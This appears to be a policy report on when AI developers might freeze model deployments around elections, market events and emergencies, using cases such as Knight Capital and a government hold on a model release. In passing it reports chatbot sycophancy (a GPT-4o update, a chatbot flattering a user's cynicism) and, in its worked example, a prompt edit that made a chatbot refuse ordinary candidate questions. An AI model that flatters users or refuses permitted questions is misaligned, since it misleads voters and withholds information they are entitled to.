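A rerun is also unlikely after most chatbot faults. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), written in response to the Romanian case, advises courts to annul elections only in very exceptional circumstances. The irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. Courts can often work out how many votes a counting error affected, but the commission says the effect of campaign violations is much harder to quantify.

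A chatbot error that gave 18,000 people the wrong deadline would rarely meet that standard unless the result was very close. A fault large enough to justify a rerun might be legally reversible, but reversing it would mean months of delay and perhaps years of argument. The Romanian case is therefore a weak reason to assume a smaller *L*.

### If nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that nobody can estimate *p* or *L*. A 2% chance of a serious fault and a loss of 10,000 voters are both guesses. A developer could choose low numbers to justify shipping, or high ones to look cautious.

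The developer can still use the rule to rank updates. Updates that are ready on the same day have the same *T*. If their faults would take about as long to find and correct, and would do similar damage, P(*D* + *C* > *T*) and *L* are the same too. The developer can then rank the updates by *p*/*b*, the risk for each unit of benefit, and hold back those at the top. It needs to know only roughly how much riskier a new model is than a corrected polling address. Meta's engineers already rank code changes by risk during their freezes. The ranking is less reliable if the possible damage differs, as it would between a political filter and a spreadsheet tool, and it does not show how many updates to hold back.

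Large errors in estimating *L* also cause much smaller errors in the length of the window. With a daily benefit of 5, the original example gives a window of 7 days. The window grows to 13.5 days if *L* is ten times larger and shrinks to 2.3 days if *L* is ten times smaller. Two people who used those values would disagree about the stakes by a factor of 100, but both would choose a window between two days and two weeks. If some faults are slow to surface, as in the 80/20 example, the range is about 2 to 18 days.

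Much longer freezes are justified only under extreme assumptions. In the original example, *p* × *L* is 40 times the daily benefit. If the developer eventually found every fault, a 90-day freeze would require a ratio of about 800,000, even with the slower faults. If 5% of faults stayed hidden until the vote no matter how early the developer shipped, the required ratio would fall to about 1,800, still 45 times the one in the example.

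## Market events and emergencies

The rule for when waiting is worthwhile assumes that the event's date is known and that the loss would be hard to undo. Most market events fit the assumption about dates better than the one about losses. Most emergencies can cause losses that are hard to undo, but their dates aren't known in advance.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described the incident in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

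The New York Stock Exchange was opening a programme for small investors' orders that morning. Knight had four weeks to prepare after the SEC approved the programme on 3 July. It wrote new code for its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. The code reused an on-off setting that had activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

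Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

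Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff had no procedure for disconnecting the router. They tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but incoming orders still carried the setting, so Power Peg started running on those servers too.

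Knight's staged rollout did not expose the fault because the programme had not yet opened and there were no eligible orders. AI developers face the same difficulty with features that they install early and activate on the day, such as the election-night vote counts in ChatGPT. They need to rehearse the activation with realistic questions, because faults may not appear while the feature is inactive.

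A freeze would not have fixed the server that Knight missed. If Knight had stopped all changes a week before the programme opened, it would have had to finish the code in about three weeks or join late. Joining late would have avoided a loss on 1 August, but the same mistake would have caused the same trouble whenever Knight joined. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the incident. It also criticised Knight for having no automatic limit to stop the router when its trades exceeded the firm's thresholds.

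Knight's attempted repair also shows that rollbacks can cause harm. An AI developer that removes a faulty system prompt may break a filter or tool that engineers have since changed to work with it. Old instructions can also be dangerous, as xAI found in July 2025 when an update to Grok restored some. Developers should therefore test rollbacks as well as releases.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). This was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The rule applies every trading day, whether or not a major event is scheduled.

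### What US exchanges must do before a change

Exchanges have stricter rules for changing their software. eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), from the online edition of US federal regulations, covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies and the largest private trading systems, among others. It doesn't cover a firm merely because it is a broker, as Knight was. An organisation under the rule must:

- test every change to its trading and related systems before using it, and keep internal controls over changes;
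- report to the SEC each quarter on the important changes it has finished, has under way or plans for the next quarter;
- notify the SEC immediately of any disruption that is more than minor, and send a written notice within 24 hours;
- review its compliance at least once a year.

The rule's main requirements for changes include no calendar-based freeze, even for the systems that open trading or handle new share offerings, which it classes as critical. US regulators have therefore relied on testing and reporting for systems where an error can cost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour.

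Regulation SCI does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic as AI developers, but it could affect them through their customers because it covers systems that others operate on an exchange's behalf. If an exchange built an AI developer's model into its market surveillance, it would probably have to test new versions before using them. The exchange could not do that if the developer changed the model without notice, so it would need a contract that guaranteed a fixed version and advance notice of updates. Such a contract would protect the exchange without stopping updates for anyone else.

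### Freezes, blackouts and quiet periods

Several other market practices sound like deployment freezes, but most of them restrict what people say or trade.

| Window | Who it binds | What it restricts | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| System change freeze | A bank, broker or exchange that adopts one | Changes to running software | Days or weeks, as the firm chooses |
| Central bank blackout | Federal Reserve policymakers and staff | Public comments and personal trading | 13 days around each two-day meeting |
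| Company blackout | Staff who may know unpublished results | Trading in the company's shares, and often comments to investors | Several weeks each quarter |
| Quiet period | A company selling shares, and others taking part in the sale | Communications that could count as an offer of shares | At least from the company's filing until the SEC declares it effective |

Only a system change freeze resembles an AI deployment freeze, and financial firms usually adopt one by choice. The Federal Reserve's *2025-2027 FOMC Trading and External Communications Blackout Calendar* gives exact dates for its blackouts, which begin on the second Saturday before each interest-rate meeting and end the day after it. Banks and AI companies do not have to stop changing their software during a blackout.

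A developer that copied the Federal Reserve's blackout dates would freeze deployments for more than a quarter of the year. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists eight windows in 2026, totaling 104 days, or 28% of the year. The October window ran from the 17th to the 29th, so a developer that also observed a two-week election freeze starting on 20 October would have released nothing for 18 days.

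A freeze of a few hours would fit the risk better. The Federal Reserve normally announces its decision at 2 p.m. Eastern, and the chair's press conference begins at 2:30. Freezing changes from noon until 4 p.m. on the eight decision days would take up 32 hours a year, and a developer would avoid introducing a new search fault just as people asked what the bank had decided. False news can move markets quickly. On 7 April 2025, a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs briefly sent US shares up sharply before the White House denied it. That report did not come from a chatbot, but it shows how little time a developer would have to correct a chatbot's false report. Investors who let AI agents trade for them are more exposed, because an agent can act on a wrong answer before anyone reads it.

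### Anthropic's share offering

An AI developer that files to sell shares can face a quiet period. According to the SEC's glossary entry *Quiet Period*, US securities law doesn't define the term, but it refers to the time around a company's filing when the company must avoid making improper offers. Regulators and courts interpret "offer" broadly, so it can include communications that might generate public interest in the company.

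Companies can still sell their products during a quiet period, even though a new AI model generates interest. The SEC's Rule 169 (2005) provides a safe harbour for regularly released factual information, including product advertisements. The company must have published similar information before, with broadly consistent timing and form. The information must also be intended for customers and others who are not acting as investors, and must not discuss the offering.

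Anthropic released a major model in the middle of its share offering, which shows how little a quiet period restricts deployment. Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and set a price range for its shares the next day, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Trading began on 19 November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

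Listing on a stock exchange may make a voluntary freeze harder to keep, because delaying a product can reduce a quarter's revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that Anthropic's filing shows who can pause a release, and advised investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. An election freeze would be a mild test, since the company would know the election dates years ahead and could include the delay in its forecasts.

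Since its listing, Anthropic has also had to follow Nasdaq's rules on important news. According to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024), a listed company must notify the exchange at least ten minutes before it publishes certain kinds of material information between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. The law firm Allen Matkins includes "new products or discoveries" among these kinds, so a model launch could qualify if it were likely to affect the share price. This notice gives Nasdaq time to consider a temporary trading halt, as Akin Gump's *Nasdaq Now Requires Notification 10 Minutes Prior to Releasing Material Information* explains.

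Of these market rules, the ten-minute notice comes closest to controlling when a listed AI developer can announce a model, but its main purpose is to protect people trading that developer's shares. If a new Claude product threatened a software company's business, halting trading in Anthropic's shares would do little for the software company's investors.

### Releases that move other companies' shares

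The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as leading American models on several tests, and DeepSeek had reported a low training cost for the model it was based on. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer of its chips.

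A fixed announcement time would not have prevented the sell-off. DeepSeek happened to release R1 on a public holiday when US stock markets were closed, and Nvidia's shares ended that week higher than they had begun it. Investors had a week to read about the model before the sell-off. The sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app over the weekend before the sell-off probably influenced its timing more than the release did.

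On 30 January 2026, Anthropic published add-ons for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one for legal tasks. Shares in legal and data companies fell heavily on 3 February, with Thomson Reuters losing about 16% and LegalZoom about 20%. Software shares had already been falling for weeks, so the add-ons were at most part of the cause.

Freezing deployments during the Federal Reserve's blackouts would have affected these releases arbitrarily. It would have delayed R1, which came out during a blackout, by about ten days, but would not have affected the Cowork add-ons, which came out the day after one ended.

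More importantly, neither price fall came from a fault. Investors had changed their minds about which companies would make money. They may have overreacted, and Nvidia recovered about half its loss the next day, but a freeze would only have postponed the news and given people who knew about the product more time to trade before everyone else. Securities law usually deals with that danger by requiring prompt disclosure and banning insider trading.

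A deployment freeze would not prevent announcements about existing products, which can also move markets. IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February 2026 after Anthropic published a post about using its existing Claude Code tool to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM machines.

A fixed announcement time could help when investors react within minutes. Many companies publish their results before trading opens or after it closes, which gives people time to read them. The New York Stock Exchange bars listed companies from releasing important news for up to five minutes after the close, while it works out final prices. An AI developer would lose almost nothing by announcing major launches in the evening. But no hour suits every market, since evening in New York is morning in Tokyo.

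### When nobody knows the date

A freeze that starts after an emergency has begun keeps in place a version that nobody has tested on the new facts.

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025, and the first tsunami waves reached Hawaii about six hours later. While the state was still under a tsunami warning, Grok told some users that officials had cancelled it, the news site SFGATE reported. The waves did little damage in Hawaii. In a worse tsunami, the false answer could have killed someone, and a 24-hour freeze that began with the earthquake would have kept the developer from correcting it until long after the first waves arrived.

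Forecasters can warn of a hurricane several days ahead, so a developer could stop risky launches before it arrives. But evacuation orders and shelter lists change until the last moment, and a chatbot's users most need current information during that period.

Freezing deployments for every emergency would also take up much of the year. According to the US Geological Survey, the world has about 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in a typical year. A one-week freeze after each would cover up to 112 days, before counting floods, wars and attacks. Many of those earthquakes happen far from towns, so a sensible trigger would depend on how many people were in danger and likely to ask the chatbot about it.

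### How chatbots handle breaking news

Tests in 2025 and early 2026 found serious errors in chatbots' answers about current events. The tests measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Test | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | About 3,000 answers to news questions in 14 languages | 45% had at least one significant problem |
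| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten chatbots' answers about ten false claims | 35% repeated the false claim, up from 18% a year earlier |
| Digital Forensic Research Lab, June 2025 | About 130,000 posts involving Grok during the Israel–Iran war | Contradictory verdicts on the same fake video |
| *Wired*, January 2026 | Four chatbots, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president | Two denied that it had happened |

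*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is the largest test of ordinary answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found major accuracy problems in 20% of them, including invented details and outdated information. Some answers still named Francis as pope several weeks after his death in April 2025. Most questions were about general news, so the study may understate errors in the first hours of a crisis.

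NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a harder test. Its staff asked about each false claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to spread it. The 35% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary users. The comparison with 2024 is more informative. Over that year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed much of the change to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also brings in unreliable pages.

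During the Israel–Iran war, Grok gave conflicting answers about whether an AI-made video of a wrecked airport was real, occasionally within minutes. Keeping the software unchanged would not have made its answers consistent, because they could vary with the question and the posts it retrieved.

In a very small test on 3 January 2026, *Wired* asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro. Gemini and Claude searched the web and described the operation, while ChatGPT and Perplexity said it had not happened. ChatGPT's training data ended long before January, and retraining the model that morning was unrealistic. Requiring it to search before answering questions about current events would have been much quicker, but a strict freeze would have blocked that change.

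The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may do better. But even Opus 4.7 did not always search the web in Anthropic's midterm tests, and in a disaster, a model that doesn't search lacks current information about which roads are open.

### Crisis rules that require change

Governments and technology companies have already written rules for online crises. The main ones call for faster changes instead of a halt.

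The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has two articles on emergencies. One of them, Article 36, lets the European Commission act when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The Commission can then require very large platforms and search engines to assess how their services contribute to the threat, take proportionate measures of their own choice against it, and report back. The requirement can last up to three months, and the Commission may extend it by up to three more.

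Article 48 covers voluntary protocols that companies and authorities prepare before a crisis. These can include displaying official information prominently, naming a contact person for the crisis and assigning more staff to moderation. A protocol must state who can activate it, how long it lasts and how it will protect fundamental rights.

These articles apply to chatbots only in part. The Commission can designate a service as very large only if it counts as an online platform or search engine and has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. Any developer could adopt the measures in Article 48 voluntarily.

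During the negotiations in 2022, digital rights groups warned that the power in Article 36 could let the Commission influence what people read in wartime with too few checks. Letting a government order an AI developer to change its chatbot's answers during an emergency would raise the same concern, especially if the government's own conduct were part of the news. Requiring the developer to publish each emergency change would let outsiders see what officials had asked for.

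The industry's protocols began with the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman broadcast it live on Facebook, which then removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies had founded in 2017, created a procedure for such events and first activated it after an attack in Halle, Germany, that October.

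When the forum activates this procedure, its members share digital fingerprints of the attacker's footage. Each company can then add the fingerprints to its filters and find copies of the footage without waiting for its own users to report them. The list of banned material grows by the hour, but the filter's software stays the same. Engineers have tested the mechanism beforehand, so staff can concentrate on deciding what belongs on the list.

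The forum activated the procedure again in May 2022, after a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast his attack on the streaming service Twitch. Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another site, Streamable, drew more than three million views before the site removed it.

Fingerprints would help an AI developer recognise a known video that a user uploads, but they would not help correct a false answer about a road or a missing person. To correct such answers, developers could share lists of confirmed hoaxes and official sources, and use these lists in safeguards they had already tested.

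### What to halt and what to speed up

An emergency rule could halt launches that have nothing to do with the emergency and make urgent corrections easier.

| Change | Sensible response in an emergency |
|---|---|
| New general model, or new image, video or voice generator | Postpone |
| New experiments on users, or unrelated edits to the system prompt | Postpone |
| Extra computing power to handle more questions | Speed up |
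| Web search for every question about the event | Switch on at once, if tested beforehand |
| Links to emergency services and official warnings | Switch on at once, if tested beforehand |
| Correction of a confirmed false answer | Ship after a second person has checked it |
| Filter against a new fake or scam | Ship after a quick test on legitimate questions |

Postponing launches during an emergency frees engineers and safety staff to respond to it and makes errors easier to trace. If a chatbot starts giving odd answers about a flood on the day its developer replaces the model, staff have to work out whether the cause is the news, the search results or the new model.

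Making changes quickly is still risky. Officials linked at least one of the November 2026 outages to patching, and Knight's attempted repair spread its original fault to seven more servers. A second person can check a corrected shelter address in a few minutes. A rewrite of everything a chatbot says about an earthquake would take much longer to check, and a link to the local emergency agency might serve people better in the meantime.

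The rule should not postpone every new product, because some are responses to the emergency itself. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Google began sending air-raid alerts to Android phones there, using a system adapted from its earthquake warnings. It had also switched off Google Maps' live traffic information for Ukraine, which could have revealed where people were gathering or troops were moving. A freeze on all deployments would have blocked both the new feature and the removal of the old one.

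## How a developer could set a window

A developer that wanted to freeze deployments before an election would have to write its own rule, because the main guidance for AI developers covers labels, testing and staffing but not freezes. The developer would have to decide which events trigger a freeze, where it applies, how long it lasts, what it covers and exempts, who can change it and how it ends.

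### What existing guidance recommends

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) cover the largest platforms and search engines in the EU. If a service can create misleading AI content, the guidelines recommend testing it on election topics before release and then releasing it in stages. They advise companies to have their election safeguards working one to six months before the election period and to keep them for at least a month afterwards. Companies should also state this period in their terms and conditions, which would be a sensible place to publish the dates of a freeze.

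A strict freeze would conflict with other parts of the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission wants companies to continually monitor their AI systems' answers about elections and act on problems. It also suggests comparing versions of a safeguard on different groups of users, but a ban on new experiments would prevent this in the last weeks before an election.

Harper (2024), in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, gives 22 recommendations on behalf of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. Developers should test answers to common election questions, in several languages, as part of every product release. They should also prepare "break-the-glass" measures, such as a label addressing a new rumour, and agree in advance how leaders will approve them quickly. Harper advises developers not to release tools that clone real people's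 voices. This is stricter than a freeze because it has no end date, but it covers only one kind of product.

In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI election content. None of its eight commitments concerns the timing of releases. The Brennan Center later scored the companies using their letters to Senator Warner, a progress update and emails. It found that Anthropic met four commitments, partly met three and missed the one on public awareness. Anthropic lost marks partly because it gave few details about its work with other companies and outside groups. A vague promise to be careful with releases near elections would be just as hard to score, so a freeze needs exact dates and a list of what it covers.

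The letters politicians and campaigners sent in 2026 don't propose a freeze either. Warner (2026) recommended labels for AI-made media, shared detection tools and ways for victims of impersonation to report it. In May, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives asked seven companies about audits and about procedures for correcting errors that campaigns or officials report, according to MeriTalk. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) listed six measures, including limits on election-related uses and regular transparency reports. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, went further in Fortune (2023) and called for a ban on AI and chatbots in electioneering. Developers could still have updated their products under his ban, which would have restricted campaigns.

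The closest precedent is WhatsApp's calendar-based freeze on significant new features in Brazil before the October 2022 election. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, committed to the freeze in February, according to Gizchina's *WhatsApp will get massive groups in the future, but not in Brazil* (2022). In April the company announced Communities, a feature that joins several groups together and lets administrators message thousands of people at once. Global Voices' *WhatsApp postpones Brazil launch of new Communities feature until after elections* (2022) reports that WhatsApp planned a global launch in September but held the feature back in Brazil until after the vote.

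### Which elections count, and where

A developer could freeze deployments for every national election and referendum in the countries it serves. That would treat all voters alike but require a great many freezes. It could instead freeze only where at least five million of its users can vote. That would keep the number of freezes manageable, but voters in small countries would lose protection. Those are often the countries where a developer has the fewest staff who know the language and the voting rules.

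The crowding is severe if each window applies worldwide. Suppose that *n* elections a year fall on random dates and the developer freezes for *w* days before each. The share of days inside at least one window is about

1 − (1 − *w*/365)ⁿ

| Length of each window | 10 elections a year | 50 elections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8% | 34% |
| 7 days | 18% | 62% |
| 14 days | 32% | 86% |
| 30 days | 58% | 99% |

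If 50 elections fell on random dates and each had a 14-day window, the developer could deploy on only about 52 days a year, in roughly seven stretches of about a week. Engineers would rush to finish before each stretch ended, and every release would contain a large batch of changes. Real elections cluster in certain seasons, so their windows overlap more and freeze fewer days, while runoffs and regional votes add frozen days.

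Limiting each window to the country that is voting removes most of this problem. With the same 50 elections and 14-day windows, about two countries on average would be in a window at any time. The developer would keep the old version running there while everyone else got the new one. It would have to pay for and monitor two versions, and the freeze would miss citizens who vote from abroad. Businesses that build on the model may also serve voters whose location the developer doesn't know.

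A developer could also freeze only the answers to election questions, everywhere. A filter would recognise such questions and send them to a version of the model that the developer had tested and fixed in advance. According to the Brennan Center's review, Anthropic already had a classifier in 2024 that identified election questions and redirected users. But the filter would miss conversations that affect voting without mentioning it, such as one in which a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user that nothing ever changes.

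A country window is the safer choice for new models and features, because it does not depend on guessing which conversations matter.

### When the window starts

The rule for when waiting is worthwhile gave windows of two days to two weeks for an ordinary update, but it doesn't set the day to count back from. Counting from polling day is simple and keeps the window short, but it doesn't protect many early voters. A seven-day window before Canada's 2025 election would have begun on 21 April, the last day of early voting, after most of the seven million early voters had cast their ballots.

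Starting the freeze when the first ballots go out protects people who vote early, but makes the freeze much longer. US law requires states to send ballots at least 45 days before a federal election to military and overseas voters who have requested them. In 2026 that deadline was 19 September, so a freeze from then until polling day would have lasted more than six weeks.

Starting the freeze fourteen days before polling day is a reasonable compromise for the United States. The first postal voters will already have voted, but they are a small part of the electorate, and the developer has more time to find and correct a fault before most people vote.

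### What the window covers and exempts

A freeze on new models alone is easy to explain, and outsiders would notice many breaches. But it would not cover edits to system prompts, filters and routing, which caused or spread several of the faults of 2025. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put two prompts to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days before the midterms. It used the public interfaces, where users control neither the model version nor the routing, tools and search. The paper also cites a 2026 study that found a small rightward drift in the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often at the time of a new release. A window should therefore restrict new models most strictly, but it should also cover other changes.

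A freeze that covers every layer closes that gap but also blocks repairs, so the rule needs a way to allow exceptions. A fixed list of exempt changes, such as security fixes, is quick to apply, but engineers can describe almost any change as a fix. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update was meant to improve answers. If a manager judges each request instead, mislabelled changes are easier to catch, but urgent repairs have to wait until the manager is free, and managers may become more lenient as requests pile up.

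A developer can combine the two by exempting a few kinds of change that are easy to recognise and sending everything else to a second person.

### Who can start or lift a freeze

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back a model. The case shows what can go wrong when officials control the timing of a release, although the request was unrelated to the midterms.

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a preview for around 20 partners on 26 June, and the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits, according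 to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month calling for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release, Fortune (2026) reported. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* adds that the order ruled out turning the framework into a "licensing regime". But OpenAI executives said the framework did not exist yet, and they could not explain how the White House was approving customers. The company sent a list of names and received feedback.

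The halt ended after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and further meetings with officials, according to Axios. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). OpenAI had complied with the halt but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

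This was a condition-based delay with no published condition and no end date. It may have been justified, since the government was worried about the model's hacking abilities. The same powers would be more troubling just before an election, because the officials who used them, or their party, could be on the ballot. Those officials could delay a model whose answers they expected to be critical of them, or clear one they liked.

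A related case had already raised doubts about the government's motives. That month, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, citing national security, told it that foreign nationals could not use them without a federal licence. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* suggested another reason, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that a government could use a pause to press developers to make their models describe the world the way it wants. The post gives no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6, but a secret approval process makes the suspicion hard to disprove.

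Some government power to stop dangerous models may still be sensible. Dario Amodei wrote in June that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In November he suggested that Congress could let a federal AI centre determine when a pause is warranted, Johnson reported. Someone with technical knowledge has to decide whether a model is too dangerous, but a freeze tied to the election calendar can start automatically, which leaves officials no discretion to abuse.

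Someone must still decide when to allow exceptions. The developer's head of safety could decide quickly and with good information, but may give in to commercial pressure. An election commission has no product to sell, but it may lack engineers, and in some countries the government controls it. The developer should probably decide, using a procedure it has published and rehearsed. Officials could request a change or a delay, and the developer would publish each request and its answer. The European Commission already recommends a similar procedure for election incidents, with senior leaders involved, rehearsals beforehand and a written record of decisions.

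### When the window ends

A fixed end date lets engineers plan and makes it harder for the developer to extend the freeze under pressure. But a disputed count may outlast the freeze. A freeze that ends only when officials certify the result covers the dispute but may last for weeks.

In 2022 WhatsApp agreed to hold back its Communities feature in Brazil until after the October runoff. In July, Brazilian prosecutors asked it to wait longer, saying that false claims about the voting system could threaten the country's stability, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil Asks WhatsApp to Delay ‘Communities’ Launch*. Their concern about the period after the vote was reasonable. On 8 January 2023, ten weeks after the runoff, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace.

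Protect Democracy's *The Shortlist* (2024) likewise advised AI companies to keep their election teams fully staffed until Inauguration Day, 76 days after the 2024 US vote. Unlike extra staffing, a freeze blocks repairs, so it should end before the monitoring does. One workable rule is to end the freeze three days after polling day and allow one seven-day extension, for reasons the developer has stated in advance. The developer would set a new window before any runoff.

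### A tiered rule

Meta blocks only its riskiest code changes during a freeze. A developer could apply the same idea to a chatbot by using three levels, all of which would apply in the voting country from 14 days before polling day until three days after it.

| Type of change | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| New or retrained models; new image, video or voice generators; new memory features | Waits until the window ends |
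| Edits to the system prompt, filters, routing or search that alter answers | Ships only with a second approval and a test on election questions before and after |
| Security fixes, corrections of voting facts, changes that the law requires | Ships after normal checks and keeps a record |

Retrained models belong in the top row because post-training changed both the persuasiveness and the accuracy of GPT-4o. Image and voice tools belong there because their output stays online after the developer fixes the tool. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, US lawmakers complained that Meta had launched a tool in the 2026 election year that could make deepfakes of users without their consent, and soon had to remove it. Harper advises developers not to use memory (stored information about a user) when answering political questions. Memory could lead a model to give people answers that match their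 existing views, and researchers would struggle to detect a pattern when every user gets a different answer.

The rule needs a few more provisions to prevent evasion:

- A change that fits two rows gets the stricter treatment.
- Giving an existing trial version to more users counts as a new release.
- The second approver must work outside the team that wrote the change.
- A rollback can go ahead with a record if the developer has tested the older version with the current filters and tools.
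- A new model can replace a dangerous one during the window only if two senior people agree that no smaller repair or rollback would work, and the developer announces the exception within a day.

Each record should contain the time, the exact change, the reason, the test results and the names of those who approved it. The developer may have to delay publishing the details of a security fix, but it can still write them down when it makes the fix.

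The rule would have had mixed results in past cases. It would have stopped the GPT-4o update before Canada's election, but a change like Grok's faulty code update of July 2025 would only have gone to a second approver, who might not have noticed the old instructions in it. In the United States in 2026, the window would have run from 20 October to 6 November, so Anthropic could have released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as it did.

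### One change, step by step

Suppose that on 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, an election official reports that a popular chatbot has been telling voters in one state that postal ballots count if they are postmarked by polling day. Ballots must actually arrive by then, so anyone who believes the chatbot may post theirs too late.

The earlier estimate was that the chatbot gets 150,000 voting questions a day. If the state has 3% of the country's adults and a third of its questions are about postal voting, about 1,500 people a day receive the wrong answer. The error would reach about 10,500 people if it weren't fixed before polling day.

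The engineers propose three changes in a single package. They would add a fixed answer with the correct deadline, add a line to the system prompt telling the model to search the web before answering any question about voting, and move users to a newer model that searches more reliably. Because the package includes a new model, the rule would delay all of it until after the election, so the person on duty asks the engineers to split it.

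A colleague checks the corrected voting fact against the state's official website, and the fixed answer goes live two hours after the error report. By then about 125 more people have seen the wrong answer.

The new line in the system prompt changes answers in every state, so it needs a second approval. The team runs 1,000 election questions with and without the line. With the line, the chatbot makes fewer factual errors but refuses 40 ordinary questions about candidates that it used to answer. The second approver sends the edit back. The engineers narrow it to questions about how, when and where to vote, which eliminates the refusals, and they ship it the next afternoon.

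The developer holds the new model back until 7 November. Its better searching would have helped some voters, but the other two changes already provide most of that benefit without the risk of unfamiliar behaviour in the last week. If the engineers couldn't have separated the parts, the two senior people would have had to weigh the harm from the wrong deadline against the risk of the new model, and they might reasonably have shipped everything together.

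### A lone developer and its rivals

A developer that freezes alone may lose customers to rivals that launch during the window. It also protects only its own users. Those who leave to try a competitor's new chatbot may end up with a less tested product just before they vote.

The commercial loss should usually be modest. A US window under the tiered rule lasts 18 days every two years, and the developer can keep training and testing models throughout. The government held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days at short notice, and OpenAI went on to release several more models that year. But a developer that finished a model on the first day of a window would have to wait more than two weeks to release it while rivals launched theirs.

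Setting an example might persuade others to follow. Johnson reported that Amodei described Anthropic's delays as a way to show that "responsible practices are possible" and use market pressure to spread them. The record so far is discouraging. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) recalls the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. An election freeze would be much less demanding for a company, so the letter's failure doesn't show that a freeze would fail too.

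### Competition law

If the main developers froze together, none would lose ground to the others. But US competition law generally bans agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead, who studies competition law and AI, explains that courts can treat such an agreement as illegal per se, meaning they condemn it without considering its reasons. Even under a more flexible test, courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

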